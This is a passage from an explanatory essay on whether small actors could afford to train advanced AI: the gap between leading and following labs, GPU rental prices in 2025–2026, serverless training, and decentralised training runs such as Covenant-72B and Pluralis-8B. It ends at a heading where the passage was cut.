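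They have little direct evidence that the gap is closing. They found that the best model costing between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens to run was quickly catching up with the best model on the market. But this comparison concerns the price of running a model, which can fall much faster than the price of training one. They had no figures for training compute, so they used the number of parameters as a rough substitute. By that measure, the gap was constant or growing. They call this evidence inconclusive. For models with 7 billion parameters, their formula predicts that the gap will be widest in about 2027, so a growing gap before then would not contradict the formula.

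A more basic difficulty is that the formula describes models learning to predict a fixed body of human text. Developers also train models on data that other models have generated, and by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and a program rewards success. Models trained in these ways could learn skills that no human text contains, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their argument applies to them. Even for ordinary text, models with similar losses can differ greatly in ability. Very few tokens in a large text collection depend on arithmetic, so a model that has learned to add may have only a slightly lower loss than one that has not.

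### Measures with and without a ceiling

In the last column of the table, the follower's disadvantage keeps growing. After ten years its avoidable loss is seven times the leader's, even though the gap between the two has become small. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a sequel by the same MIT group, explores when the ratio is the right measure and when the gap is.

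They give the example of two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the work at regular intervals, say after every few hours' worth, and wants as few failures as possible between checks. The other wants to hand over the longest task the AI can do with a tolerable risk of failure. Both prefer a better model, but one gains much more from it than the other.

Suppose a task has n steps, each step fails independently with probability ε, and the task fails if any step does. The chance of success is then (1 − ε)^n, so the longest task that succeeds with probability at least q has about −ln(q)/ε steps.

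| Chance that a step fails | Success on a 10-step task | Longest task with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.4% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 690 steps |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 6,900 steps |

The engineer who checks every ten steps gains almost nine percentage points from the first tenfold cut in errors and less than one from the next. Each cut lets the other engineer hand over tasks ten times as long. But Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute.

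They call a measure "meek" if the gap between leader and follower eventually disappears, and "mighty" if it doesn't. More exactly, let P(C) be the performance that a model reaches with effective compute C, and suppose that P changes smoothly and never falls as C grows. Then P is meek if, for every pair of growth rates b > a > 1 and every starting level C₀,

P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t grows

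Any measure with a ceiling is meek. Both actors' compute grows without limit, so both scores rise towards the same value and the difference between them shrinks towards zero.

Measures without a ceiling usually aren't meek. If their growth is reasonably regular, they are meek only if they grow more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The logarithms of the two actors' compute grow roughly as t × log b and t × log a, so the ratio between them settles at log b / log a. Taking the logarithm again turns this constant ratio into a constant difference. On a measure equal to log log C, the leader's advantage therefore never disappears. With the rates used above, it settles at about 0.62.

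Very few useful measures grow that slowly. Going from 10^20 to 10^40 FLOP would raise log log C by only about 0.7. If performance rises with the logarithm of compute, already a severe case of diminishing returns, the leader's advantage keeps growing by the same amount every year. Diminishing returns alone are therefore not enough to close the gap.

The same test can produce a measure with a ceiling, such as a score out of 100, or one without, such as the number of nines in a reliability figure (99%, 99.9%, 99.99%). In chess, even a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a bigger computer adds almost nothing to the chance of beating a human, though it may still decide a game against another chess program.

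Fogelson and colleagues apply the idea to data from METR, a group that tests how long a task AI models can complete. METR measures a task by the time it takes a person, and found that the length at which models succeed half the time had doubled about every seven months. Fogelson and colleagues project this trend forward and compare the leader with a follower that started at GPT-4's level and kept its budget fixed. On their assumptions, the follower moves along the trend at about 55% of the leader's speed. Their constants give the following:

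| Years after GPT-4 | Leader's task length | Follower's task length | Leader's success on a 4-hour task | Follower's success on a 4-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 24% | 11% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 87% | 41% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.9% | 92% |

After ten years in the projection, the follower is only eight percentage points behind the leader on four-hour tasks, but the leader can take on tasks that amount to about seven years of full-time work, and the follower less than two weeks. Fogelson and colleagues describe the projection as stylised and not a forecast. The simple step-by-step model also can't explain all of the growth in task length. In the table of losses, the leader's avoidable loss falls by a factor of about 1.5 a year. If errors fell at the same rate, tasks would get only 1.5 times as long each year, whereas a doubling every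 seven months makes them more than three times as long.

The follower here is also richer than any small actor, because GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. A follower with $10 million would reach each point in the table about 1.7 years later.

Fogelson and colleagues also consider secret methods. They argue that followers still eventually catch up on any bounded measure, as long as shared progress does not stop completely. So far, open-weight models have often matched the leaders within a year. But their result concerns the very long run and gives no date for catching up. The gap can grow for years before it shrinks, and if compute or algorithms reach a hard limit first, the follower may never get close to the measure's ceiling.

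### A fixed level or a lead over others

AGI, as defined at the start, is a fixed level of ability. Like a test with a pass mark, it is a bounded measure, so a model that exceeds the mark scores no higher than one that just reaches it. If more compute and better algorithms can produce AGI, and both keep improving for everyone, a small actor will eventually be able to train one. That may be enough for someone who wants an AGI to do research or run a business.

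Catching up may not be enough to compete. Pilz and colleagues point to work such as automated share trading or arguing a case in court, where the reward goes to whoever is slightly better. Fogelson and colleagues add that if a contract always goes to the best model, the leader can win every time even if its advantage shrinks to almost nothing. An early leader may also keep its customers because switching is inconvenient. Google, for example, might keep them by building its AI into its search engine and office software.

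The leader can also run more copies. A company that can afford a thousand times as many chips as a rival can do roughly a thousand times as much work with an equally capable AGI. It could use those copies to improve its own chips and algorithms, and Pilz and colleagues note that this might extend its lead. Progress would then no longer be shared in the way the convergence argument requires. By the time a small actor trained an AGI three years after the leaders, they might have used millions of AGIs to build something better.

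A lead over others gives little protection against some dangers. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes treats the ability to cause a pandemic as depending mainly on an actor's absolute capability, not its capability relative to others. He doubts that the owners of better systems would protect everyone else, and cites gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Many clever people and powerful institutions have not managed to ban it, and most of them aren't trying.

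Pilz and colleagues are more hopeful about defence, at least in some fields. A leader's model could find flaws in software before a weaker model exploits them, and the delay before others catch up gives governments time to prepare. They expect defence to be harder in biology, where even a very good model may not find a cure for a poison that a weaker one designed. The tools for designing such a poison may not even need much compute to train. They note that AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, which would cost roughly $200 at the standard conversion. It is not a weapon, but it shows that a narrow tool can be both powerful and cheap to train.

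Fogelson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of dangerous ability, and the distinction supports parts of both arguments. Some harms become possible once a model passes a fixed level, such as being able to guide a beginner through the key steps of making a biological weapon, and followers will eventually reach that level. Other dangers, such as how many targets an attacker can hit or how quickly it can adapt to a defender, have no obvious ceiling, and a better-funded defender could stay ahead on these. Defence also has to work against every actor who passes the dangerous level. If a single uncontrolled AGI is enough for a catastrophe, the number of people able to train one matters more than how far they are behind the leaders.

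In the models above, everyone also gets at least roughly the same performance from the same amount of compute, but Byrnes expects performance to depend on compute in a completely different way for his new kind of AI. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he points out that even transformers and the older networks they replaced improve at different rates as compute grows. If a small team found a method that needed a thousandth of the compute, a rival's larger budget would be of little use until the rival had the method too. The models of Pilz and Gundlach would apply only once the method had spread, and by then the small team might already have AGI.

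## Does renting by the second make training cheaper?

Most of the forecasts so far assume that a small actor can rent as much computing as its budget covers, and that rents fall as chips improve. Renting makes small and irregular jobs much cheaper, mainly because the renter doesn't pay for idle machines. A long training run benefits less because its machines are hardly ever idle.

### What renting saves

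A run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 320 H100s for 90 days. If each chip cost $30,000, a typical round figure, buying them would cost $9.6 million before adding servers, networking and electricity. Renting them at $3 an hour costs $2.1 million. Renting therefore saves a lot for an actor who trains one model and then stops, but not for one who trains all year round, because about 14 months of rent equals the price of the chip.

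Billing by the second saves almost nothing on a training run that lasts 2,160 hours (90 days). With hourly billing, the customer would pay for at most one extra hour per chip, or about 0.05% of the bill. A two-minute job, however, would cost 30 times as much if billed by the hour.

Serverless billing takes the idea further by charging only while the customer's code runs. Suppose that a customer rents an ordinary machine for r dollars an hour but uses it only a fraction u of the time. Each useful hour then costs r/u. A serverless provider that charges s dollars for each hour of use is cheaper if:

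s < r/u

A website that needs a machine for 5% of the day could pay a serverless provider almost 20 times the ordinary rate and still save money. A training run needs its machines almost all the time, so a serverless provider would have to charge about the ordinary rate or less to compete. Chips spend much of a run waiting for data, but the customer pays for that time under every form of renting.

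Renting also saves the work of installing and maintaining machines, which matters to a team of three. It doesn't lower the seller's price or make chips less scarce, and the renter still needs many chips at once. In ordinary large-scale training, each chip works on its own share of the data, then they all combine their corrections to the model before starting the next step. If one chip drops out, the rest have to wait. A thousand chips that become free at different times in different places are therefore a poor substitute for a thousand linked ones.

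### Tests of serverless training

Jiang, Gan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Demystifying Serverless Machine Learning Training*, tested how far serverless computing could go. They built a system called LambdaML on Amazon's Lambda service. Lambda functions had no way to contact one another, so LambdaML passed everything through a storage service:

1. Each function loads its share of the training data and calculates a correction to the model.
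2. It writes the correction to storage as a file.
3. One function collects all the files, merges them and writes the result back.
4. The others keep checking until the merged file appears, then read it, update their copies of the model and start the next round.

To get around Lambda's 15-minute limit, each function saved its progress shortly before its time was up and started a replacement, which carried on from there.

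Jiang and colleagues compared renting by the second with using ten ordinary rented machines for two jobs. One job trained a simple statistical classifier on simulated physics data, and the other trained MobileNet, a small image-recognition network. Both included preparing the data and trying several training settings.

| Job | Serverless | Ordinary rented machines |
|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | 96 seconds, $0.47 | 233 seconds, $0.31 |
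| MobileNet | 1,712 seconds, $8.37 | 1,350 seconds, $1.74 |

Serverless computing finished the simple job in less than half the time but cost 50% more. It was slower at training MobileNet and cost almost five times as much. None of these machines had GPUs. When Jiang and colleagues trained MobileNet on rented GPUs, training took an eighth as long as on the best serverless set-up and cost about a tenth as much.

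They explain the results by dividing up the time a job takes:

time = start-up + loading data + rounds × (communication + calculation)

Ten functions start in 1.2 seconds, while ten rented machines take 132. After that, the functions fall behind in every round. For w workers training a model of m megabytes, over a channel that carries B megabytes a second with a delay of L seconds, communication in one round takes:

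serverless: (3w − 2) × (m/(wB) + L)

rented machines: (2w − 2) × (m/(wB) + L)

The serverless factor is larger because storage can't merge the files, so a function has to fetch them and put the result back. MobileNet is 12 megabytes. With ten workers and the speeds Jiang and colleagues measured, a round of communication takes about 2.8 seconds through storage and 0.19 seconds between rented machines. The functions start sooner, but the rented machines catch up after about 50 rounds. Training a large language model takes tens of thousands of rounds or more, and the model is thousands of times larger than MobileNet. At the measured storage speed, a single function would need over three hours to read the parameters of Llama 3 405B once.

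Some of this is out of date, because serverless providers have since added GPUs. Jiang and colleagues calculated that training MobileNet on serverless functions could cost 18% less than on rented GPU machines if the functions had GPUs at ordinary rents and much faster links to a central machine that did the merging. Other researchers later tried to cut the cost of serverless training (*MLLess*, 2022) and to automate it (*SMLT*, 2022).

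A more recent attempt used GPUs and a language model. Cowen and colleagues estimated that Modal, their serverless computing company, had about 300,000 idle GPU-hours a month on chips at or near the H100's class. If all of them were H100s, they could do 10^24 FLOP in ten weeks. But Modal had to be able to take a chip back within a fraction of a second, and software designed to keep training running when chips were lost did not work well with its network. Fees for moving data between clouds also rose sharply. The team went back to inference and to evolutionary algorithms, which need little communication. A customer can avoid both problems by booking a fixed cluster in one building, but that is much like renting before serverless computing existed.

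### The price of an H100-hour

The research firm SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers of computing every month and publishes the price range of the middle half of one-year H100 contracts. The last column shows the cost of a 10^24 FLOP training run at the midpoint of that range.

| Period | One-year contract, per H100-hour | Midpoint | Cost of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | $3.05 | $2.1 million |
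| First quarter of 2024 | $2.50–3.10 | $2.80 | $1.9 million |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.00 | $1.4 million |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 | $1.2 million |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 | $1.6 million |

H100 rents fell for two and a half years, as optimists expected, then rose by almost 40% in five months. Most people in the market had thought they would fall further once Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived in large numbers. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise mainly to demand for AI agents, especially for writing code. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in a quarter, to over $30 billion. Memory prices also rose sharply, and server makers raised their own prices by even more, which led some operators to delay or cancel new data centres. By February 2026, on-demand H100s had sold out. Customers who already had them kept them,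 and some sublet parts of their clusters.

Rents kept rising after that. Nebius, a large GPU cloud, charged $2.95 an hour for an on-demand H100 in May and $4.50 from 1 October, according to Scott's *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices* (2026). Its managers thought they could already sell all their 2027 capacity. By late November, H100 rents had risen nearly 60% in a year, according to Sing Tao Daily's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026).

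These figures come from different kinds of price, so joining them into one series isn't safe. A seller of on-demand machines usually keeps the same price for months while the share of its machines in use rises and falls. During a shortage, the advertised price can therefore look reasonable even when nothing is left to rent. SemiAnalysis's index of short-term prices only fell from $2.84 to $2.80 between October 2025 and March 2026, while prices for one-year contracts rose by almost 40%. Buyers and sellers negotiate those contracts privately, and most of the market's volume is in contracts of six months or more.

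The index that stood at $2.74 in mid-October tracks completed rentals, so it excludes advertised prices that nobody pays. But it gives more weight to larger rentals, as EconoTimes notes, and therefore to the prices big customers pay. The median advertised rate of $3.53, from 36 listings by 34 sellers, is probably closer to what a newcomer with a payment card would have paid.

### The price cuts of November 2026

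In late November, rental prices for newer chips began to fall. SpaceX, which rents out computing on a very large scale, cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. Parekh (2026) points out in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that large customers such as Anthropic and Google were already paying about this much, so small renters had been paying extra because chips were scarce. Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. SpaceX offered them to new renters at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate.

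The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30–40% within weeks, according to a summary of its reporting in Cailian Press's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%* (2026). The summary attributes the fall to new US export rules, which had left more chips for American customers, and to weaker demand caused by more expensive credit and delays in building data centres. Tight credit has also been used to explain the rise in H100 rents. Both explanations could be right if companies that can't borrow for new machines keep renting old ones.

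The cuts haven't yet made computing cheap. Rents for the B200, a Blackwell model, had fallen by about 9% since early November but were still 48% higher than in late August. In the week to 28 November they rose again by 4.7%, and H100 and H200 rents also rose, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). But Parekh cites a JPMorgan estimate that manufacturers will ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026. If demand grows more slowly than shipments, rents could fall a long way.

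### How chips can improve while rents rise

Epoch AI's figure of a 49% annual improvement in chip performance per dollar applies to companies that buy chips. The improvement was uneven, with performance per dollar hardly changing until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as buyers moved to Blackwell. Renters benefit only if the companies that rent out the chips pass on the savings.

Competition would normally force chip owners to pass the gains from a better chip on to renters. A B200 can do about 2.25 times as much arithmetic per second as an H100. If renters cared only about arithmetic and both chips were plentiful, a B200 at $4.50 an hour would push the H100's rent down to $2. But when chips of every kind are scarce, the rent depends on how much the highest bidders can earn with them. SemiAnalysis thought that AI tools were worth five to ten times what they cost to use, so rents could rise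 much further before customers stopped renting. A better chip can then raise the owner's profit without making the renter better off.

Demand for running large models seems to have made rented chips a worse buy for training in 2026. At the late November price of $9.52 an hour, a B200 running at 40% of its top speed delivers about 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, compared with 4.8 × 10^17 in the standard conversion, which is based on the older H100. Customers who run large models will pay extra for the B200's memory and faster links between chips, which help less with training. The H200 is a clearer case, because it does arithmetic no faster than an H100 but had a market rate of $6.53 an hour in November.

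The argument from falling costs depends heavily on whether the computing is bought or rented. Between the first half of 2023 and March 2026, the midpoint price of one-year H100 contracts fell from $3.05 to $2.35, so a dollar of rent bought only 1.3 times as much computing, a gain of about 9% a year. At that rate, the wait for a 10^27 FLOP run to fit a $10 million budget would be about 60 years instead of 13.

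Such a long wait is unlikely, because the comparison ends during a severe shortage that new factories and data centres should eventually relieve. Ending the comparison in October 2025, before the shortage, gives an improvement of 26% a year and a wait of about 23 years. But shortages may keep returning as AI becomes more useful, and a renter has to pay the price at the time of the run. Two small actors with equal budgets could get very different amounts of computing if one started in October 2025 and the other a year later.

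### One run under each form of renting

Amazon has long advertised savings of up to 90% for spot machines and up to 72% for customers who commit to one or three years. These are maximums across all its machines, and discounts on scarce AI chips are usually smaller. In October 2025, the midpoint of SemiAnalysis's price range for one-year H100 contracts was 35% below the midpoint for on-demand rental.

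A year's commitment saves money only if the customer uses the whole year. The 10^24 FLOP run takes 320 chips for 90 days, so a customer who reserved 320 chips for a year would pay for about 275 days of idle time, unless it could find other work for the chips or sublet them. It could keep the discount by reserving 80 chips and letting the run take the full year, but better methods might make the model out of date by the time it was finished.

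Spot renting has a different hidden cost, which is the time lost to interruptions. The run needs 40 servers with eight chips each. If the seller takes back each server once every ten days on average, the run will lose a server and stop about every six hours. If the customer saves the model once an hour, each interruption wastes half an hour of work on average, and finding a replacement and restarting might take another half-hour. The customer would then lose about a sixth of the rented time. A run on a single server would stop only once every ten days, so spot renting suits a hobbyist better than a start-up with a large cluster.

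| Form of renting | Price per H100-hour | Cost of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| On-demand, median advertised rate in October 2026 | $3.53 | $2.5 million |
| On-demand from Nebius, October 2026 | $4.50 | $3.1 million |
| One-year contract at the March 2026 rate, 80 chips in use all year | $2.35 | $1.6 million |
| One-year contract at the same rate, 320 chips in use for 90 days | $2.35 | $6.6 million |
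| Spot at half the median advertised rate, with a sixth of the time lost | $1.77 | $1.5 million |

The spot discount in the last row is an assumption, and an optimistic one for 2026. In March, customers were competing for spot B200s at Amazon at $14 an hour. Two months later, Nebius was charging $6.10 an hour for the newer B300 on demand. Spot discounts depend on unused capacity, so they shrink or disappear in a shortage.

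The table has no row for serverless renting because it would not save money here. Every chip is busy for the whole run, so the customer would pay for the same 690,000 GPU-hours at the provider's rate. A small actor can save a lot by paying only for the time used on short jobs, such as testing an idea for 20 minutes or adapting an existing model with a few hours of training. Even the best choice in the table cuts the bill by only about 40% from the median on-demand rate. That saving is useful, but it is much smaller than the factor of ten that separates one of the three budgets from the next size of run.

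### Who can rent a large cluster

In early 2026, customers who could afford to rent GPUs often couldn't get them. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half of the sellers it asked had none left, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some large GPU clouds had stopped renting out single servers. Most big sellers want a contract of at least a year and prefer two or three, and customers typically pay about 25% in advance. For 80 chips rented for a year at $2.35 per chip-hour, the advance payment would be about $410,000.

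Sellers have good reasons to prefer large customers. One big contract takes less work than dozens of small ones, and a seller can borrow against a five-year contract to pay for the data centre. The largest deals cover tens of thousands of chips. At the extreme, Anthropic rents the whole of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre for $1.25 billion a month, according to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. At that rate, $10 million would cover less than six hours.

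A small actor doesn't need anything so large. Spread over 90 days at $3 an hour, $1 million pays for about 150 H100s and $10 million for about 1,500. The November price cuts were aimed at customers of roughly this size. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said that rents were falling for groups of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer, while some tightly connected clusters were becoming much more expensive. Training needs tightly connected GPUs, so a small actor may not get the full benefit of the lower rents. Smaller firms are getting offers again. The head of Featherless AI, a start-up, said that the company had obtained Blackwell chips for three to five years at 20% below October's average rent, but a contract that long is of little use to someone who wants to train one model.

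Governments have also begun to restrict who can rent. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or any country under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department agency that issued the rule, says the aim is to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get around limits on buying chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes further licence requirements for shipping chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US companies.

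To comply with the remote-access restriction, a data centre has to know where its corporate customers are based and who owns them. The restriction depends on the customer's nationality and the amount of computing, not on what the customer intends to train, so it would not stop a start-up in California or Lagos from attempting AGI. Such a start-up would still be fairly visible, because renting 1,500 linked chips for three months requires negotiating with the seller. A hobbyist with $10,000 would attract far less attention, but could rent only one eight-chip server for about 17 days.

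## Can scattered machines or web browsers replace a data centre?

A small actor who can't rent a linked cluster might try decentralised training, which joins scattered machines over ordinary internet links to train a single model. Many people own graphics cards that sit idle for most of the day, and many companies have spare servers. Several groups have trained models this way, and the largest run with a known total used about $1 million worth of computing at the standard conversion. Slow links have been less of an obstacle than finding enough good machines.

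### Why training needs fast links

In ordinary training, the machines have to combine their corrections to every parameter after each step. Otherwise they would produce many different models, each trained on a small part of the text.

Data centres have special wiring for this exchange. Chips in one server can send each other hundreds of gigabytes a second, and servers can send each other tens of gigabytes a second, according to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report on a decentralised training run by the start-up Pluralis Research. A typical home connection uploads 60 megabits a second, which is less than a hundredth of a gigabyte.

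Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what this would mean for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The model's parameters change once for every 63 million tokens:

14.8 trillion ÷ 63 million ≈ 235,000 updates

For each update, a machine sends a 32-bit number for every parameter and receives another one back:

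2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

Making 235,000 updates at eight days each would take about 5,000 years. More volunteers would not shorten this, because each would still have to send and receive the full set of numbers.

### Exchanging less data

The simplest remedy is to exchange corrections less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each machine trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps without contacting the others. The machines then average their changes to each parameter, and all resume training from the result. Exchanging corrections once every 500 steps cuts the traffic 500-fold, which reduces the 5,000 years to ten.

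The copies drift apart between exchanges, which makes the final model worse, and the effect grows with the number of machines. With eight machines, matching the quality of ordinary training takes 1.5 times as much compute. If every further eightfold increase in machines multiplied the compute needed by another 1.5, a run on 10,000 machines would need six times as much compute as one in a data centre. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and it goes far beyond any run so far. If it held, a run of 10^24 FLOP would need $12.5 million worth of computing instead of $2.1 million.

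Machines can also compress what they send. Covenant AI, which organised the largest of the runs described below, divides most of the model into blocks of 4,096 parameters and sends only the 64 biggest changes in each block. Each change takes 2 bits for its rough size and 12 bits for its position in the block:

(4,096 × 32 bits) ÷ (64 × 14 bits) ≈ 146

Each machine stores the changes it didn't send and adds them to the next round, so small but persistent corrections are eventually sent. Covenant AI's machines also trained for 30 steps between exchanges. Together with the compression, this cuts the traffic about 4,400-fold. With the same reduction, the exchanges in the DeepSeek example would take a little over a year.

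Compression loses some information, but the damage looks modest. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1, an early decentralised model that used both remedies, is about as capable as a conventional model trained with similar compute at about the same time. *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026) tests a newer method in which each machine sends selected parameters to a few randomly chosen partners instead of to all the others. With 32 copies of a model, it got better results than earlier partner-to-partner methods while sending less data. It also reduces the loss of quality as the number of copies grows, but the test model had only 134 million parameters.

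All these methods require every participant to hold the whole model. At two bytes per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 1.3 terabytes, far more than any home computer can hold in memory. Splitting the model by layers avoids this requirement. One machine runs the first few layers and passes its results to a machine with the next few, and so on. The corrections then pass back through the machines in reverse order.

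The machines now exchange data for every passage of text instead of once per update. In the model that Pluralis trained, a passage of 4,096 tokens produces 5,120 numbers per token at each handover, or 671 megabits in total. Sending this at 200 megabits a second takes over three seconds, while the calculation typically takes about 0.3 seconds. Pluralis therefore designed the layers so that their results can be fully described with a hundredth as many numbers. This restriction reduces the adjustable parameters from about 12 billion to 8.6 billion, though Avraham and colleagues found no harm to learning in smaller tests.

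Splitting a model by layers also slows training. The other groups of layers have to wait for the slowest one, and each machine repeats its forward calculation before doing the backward one, which raises the arithmetic from six FLOP per parameter per token to eight. Slow links delay larger models less, because doubling the width of a layer doubles the traffic but quadruples the calculation, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting.

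Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because a machine that has downloaded the model can attempt tasks without contacting other machines. A central group of machines collects the scored attempts and updates the model. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines generated attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model and used four times as much compute as the machines that updated it.

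The remote machines usually work with a version of the model that is two to five updates old, so the central group has to repeat part of the calculation with the current version. INTELLECT-2's training also discarded every group of attempts that contained no useful comparison. More fundamentally, the method needs a capable model to start from, and INTELLECT-2 started from the existing QwQ-32B. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

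### Two runs with different kinds of machine

Covenant AI began training Covenant-72B on 12 September 2025, according to templarresearch, in *Checkpoint One*. The model has 72 billion parameters and learned from 1.1 trillion tokens:

6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

This much computing costs about $990,000 at the standard conversion, almost exactly the middle of the three budgets.

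Anyone could join without permission, but a participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. *Orion-100B* (Cruz), a report on a rival project, prices such a machine at about $50 an hour. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 70 participants contributed over the whole run. At most 20 could contribute to any one update, and an average of 16.9 did. A checking program tested whether each submission improved the model's predictions, and a blockchain network called Bittensor rewarded useful work. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent 70 seconds exchanging data, so their chips were training for about 94.5% of the time.

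The actual bill was probably higher than $990,000. Each participant processed about 11.8 million tokens per round, so the accepted work took roughly 33,000 machine-hours, or $1.6 million at Cruz's price. On average, another seven or eight participants submitted work that the checking program left out. Including them brings the total to about $2.4 million. Someone who rented a single cluster wouldn't need these spare participants.

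Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre in 2023 on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B did worse on several tests of common sense. Lidin and colleagues think that differences in data explain most of these gaps. Better text may also have hidden a loss from the decentralised method, so the comparison can't show how much the method reduced quality. Still, Covenant-72B shows that about 20 machines in different places can train a large, working model.

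Pluralis used much smaller machines for Pluralis-8B, which it trained over 40 days in May and June 2026. It split the 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven groups of layers and trained it on 500 billion tokens. Contributors supplied 330 machines in total but only about 60 at a time, and more than half had RTX 4090 or 5090 gaming cards. To join, a machine needed a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of system memory and a 200-megabit connection, which rules out most home computers.

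Avraham and colleagues measured 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP of computing, worth about $64,000. The machines had a combined top speed equal to that of about 40 H100s, but processed 63% as many tokens as a centralised H100 cluster with the same top speed would have. They therefore did the work of about 25 H100s, which would cost $72,000 to rent for 40 days at $3 an hour each.

Pluralis itself did much of that work. The company ran all the machines for the first and last groups of layers, which made up 30% of the combined top speed, and four machines in each of the other five groups. The contributors' machines sent in their parameters, but only the company's machines averaged them. The model learned almost as well as a centralised version with the same compressed design, so the comparison doesn't measure any harm from the compression.

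Pluralis had more volunteers than it could take. Machines at 612 internet addresses tried to join, but only 208 of those addresses got in, and nearly all the refusals came when the run was full. Each extra copy of a group of layers adds traffic and makes it harder to keep the copies alike, so a project can't simply accept everyone who offers a machine.

### Bigger models with less training

Developers have since announced models with more parameters, but a parameter count measures a model's size, not how much training it has received.

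| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost at the standard conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | $125,000 |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | $600,000 |
| Covenant-72B (2025–26) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | $990,000 |
| Pluralis-8B (May–June 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | $64,000 |
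| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | $1,400 |
| Pluralis-13B (September 2026) | 13 billion | 62 billion | 4.9 × 10^21 | $10,000 |

INTELLECT-1 ran on at most 14 machines at once (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*). Consilience had a much larger training budget, but the version that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24.2% on MMLU, just below the 25% expected from guessing. Its developer then began training several new models in parallel instead (Nous Research, *The Next Phase of Psyche*). Pluralis-13B was a test of new software (Pluralis, *What is Agora?*).

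Orion-100B ran on 48 single A100 chips, an older Nvidia model, in five US data centres. It trained about 65% as fast as it would have on chips in one place, not counting pauses to combine the copies. Cruz calls this an economically compelling case for training large models on scattered machines, because A100s rent for as little as $1.25 an hour. But at the reported speed, including pauses, a dollar bought only about 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP, just over half the standard conversion. The chips' slowness outweighed their low hourly price, so a small actor would have spent more on the same training. The team stopped after two days because of the cost.

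A project called Teutonic avoids exchanging corrections. Participants download the best model so far, train it further on their own machines and submit the result. If a submission predicts text clearly better than the current best model, it becomes the new starting point. Between June and August 2026, the project compared 2,163 submissions and accepted 203, so more than 90% added nothing to the final model. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports an average of 62.3% on eleven tests for the finished model, against 57.6% for Covenant-72B, which has eight times as many parameters.

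The participants chose their own data and hardware, and the model card gives no total for their compute. It also leaves open whether any of the training data contained the test questions. Even if the scores are sound, each participant must be able to train the whole model, so this method doesn't help people with small machines build a large model.

TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live* reports that Teutonic's founder promised a trillion-parameter model. The next model has 110 billion parameters and uses about 7 billion of them per token. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes an untrained starting version with random parameters. Victor's *Bittensor This Week* reports that another Bittensor project demonstrated training a 176-billion-parameter model on four internet-linked machines. No run since July 2026 whose total training compute is known has come close to Covenant-72B's.

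### Training in a web browser

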